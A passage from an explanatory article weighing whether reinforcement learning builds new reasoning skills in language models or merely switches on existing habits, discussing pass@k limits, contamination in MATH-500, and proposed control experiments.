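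Correct rewards also took the model past what Wu and colleagues considered the untrained model's limit, which gives some support to the view that reinforcement learning can build abilities. But elsewhere in the paper they take success within 16 attempts as a plausible upper limit, which is low. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has only a 15 per cent chance of solving it within 16.

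Contamination also complicates the opposing case. Yue and colleagues used Qwen models and MATH-500 in many of their tests, so some of the base models' rare successes may have been memorized answers. This probably doesn't overturn their conclusion, because they found the same pattern with a Llama model and with recent programming problems. And given the first 60 per cent of each Minerva question, Qwen2.5-7B could complete only 0.4 per cent of them.

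### A general skill or a general habit?

Suppose a model trains only on algebra and then improves at geometry, programming and previously unpublished logic puzzles. Training may have built a general skill, such as breaking a problem into parts it can solve. Or it may have switched on a general tendency, such as reasoning for longer or checking an answer before giving it. In that case, the model might already have known all the geometry it needed but usually stopped reasoning too soon.

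Wide transfer could mean that reinforcement learning revealed an ability or that it built one. A disposition is useful in almost every subject, so switching on an existing one could improve results in many of them. The argument from small hints is weaker here than it was for prompts, because thousands of rewarded attempts may teach a good deal.

The table shows some ways to separate the two.

| Control | If training built a general skill | If it switched on a disposition |
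|---|---|---|
| Get the untrained model to reason as long as the trained one and check its work | It stays well behind | It nearly catches up |
| Train another copy with rewards for longer reasoning or checking, whether or not the answer is right | It improves little | It improves about as much |
| Set tasks where careful reasoning helps but the supposed skill is no use | The trained model gains little | It gains there too |
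| Set tasks that need the skill but allow little room for extra reasoning | The trained model keeps some advantage | It loses most of it |

The first control is the easiest to run, but telling the model to think longer may not be enough. The tester could add worked examples of careful reasoning on unrelated problems, or make the model continue whenever it stops early. The tester can also look at the untrained model's repeated attempts at a single problem. If its longer attempts succeed about as often as the trained model's, length probably explains much of the difference. Comparing attempts at different problems would be misleading, because harder problems tend to produce longer answers.

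Yao and colleagues ran something like the second control. Checking before finishing and avoiding repetition were the two habits that best predicted their agents' success. They added a reward for checking to one training run and a penalty for repetition to another. Each changed the intended habit, but only the repetition penalty noticeably improved overall performance. So a habit that correlates with success doesn't necessarily cause it, and testers should change a habit directly before crediting it with a model's gains.

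The last two controls depend on choosing the right tasks. Limiting a model's reasoning may also prevent it from using a real skill that takes several written steps, so a drop in performance would be weak evidence on its own. The evidence would be stronger if the untrained model caught up when it reasoned for longer and the trained model also improved on unrelated tasks where care helps.

All four controls need new problems, preferably generated after the model's pretraining ended. Comparing against a copy of the model trained with random rewards would also help, because any improvement in that copy can't have come from learning which answers were correct.

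Even if a disposition explains the transfer, the training may have built that disposition. Qu describes work by Gandhi and colleagues on habits such as checking an answer and going back after a mistake. Models that started without these habits improved less from the same reinforcement learning, but they improved more if they were first pretrained further on text rich in these habits. A tester can count how often the model checks its work before reinforcement learning. If it does so in one attempt out of 50, reinforcement learning has probably made an existing habit more common. If it never does so in thousands of attempts at many kinds of problem, there is a good case that training built the habit, even if the mathematical ability it brought out was already there.
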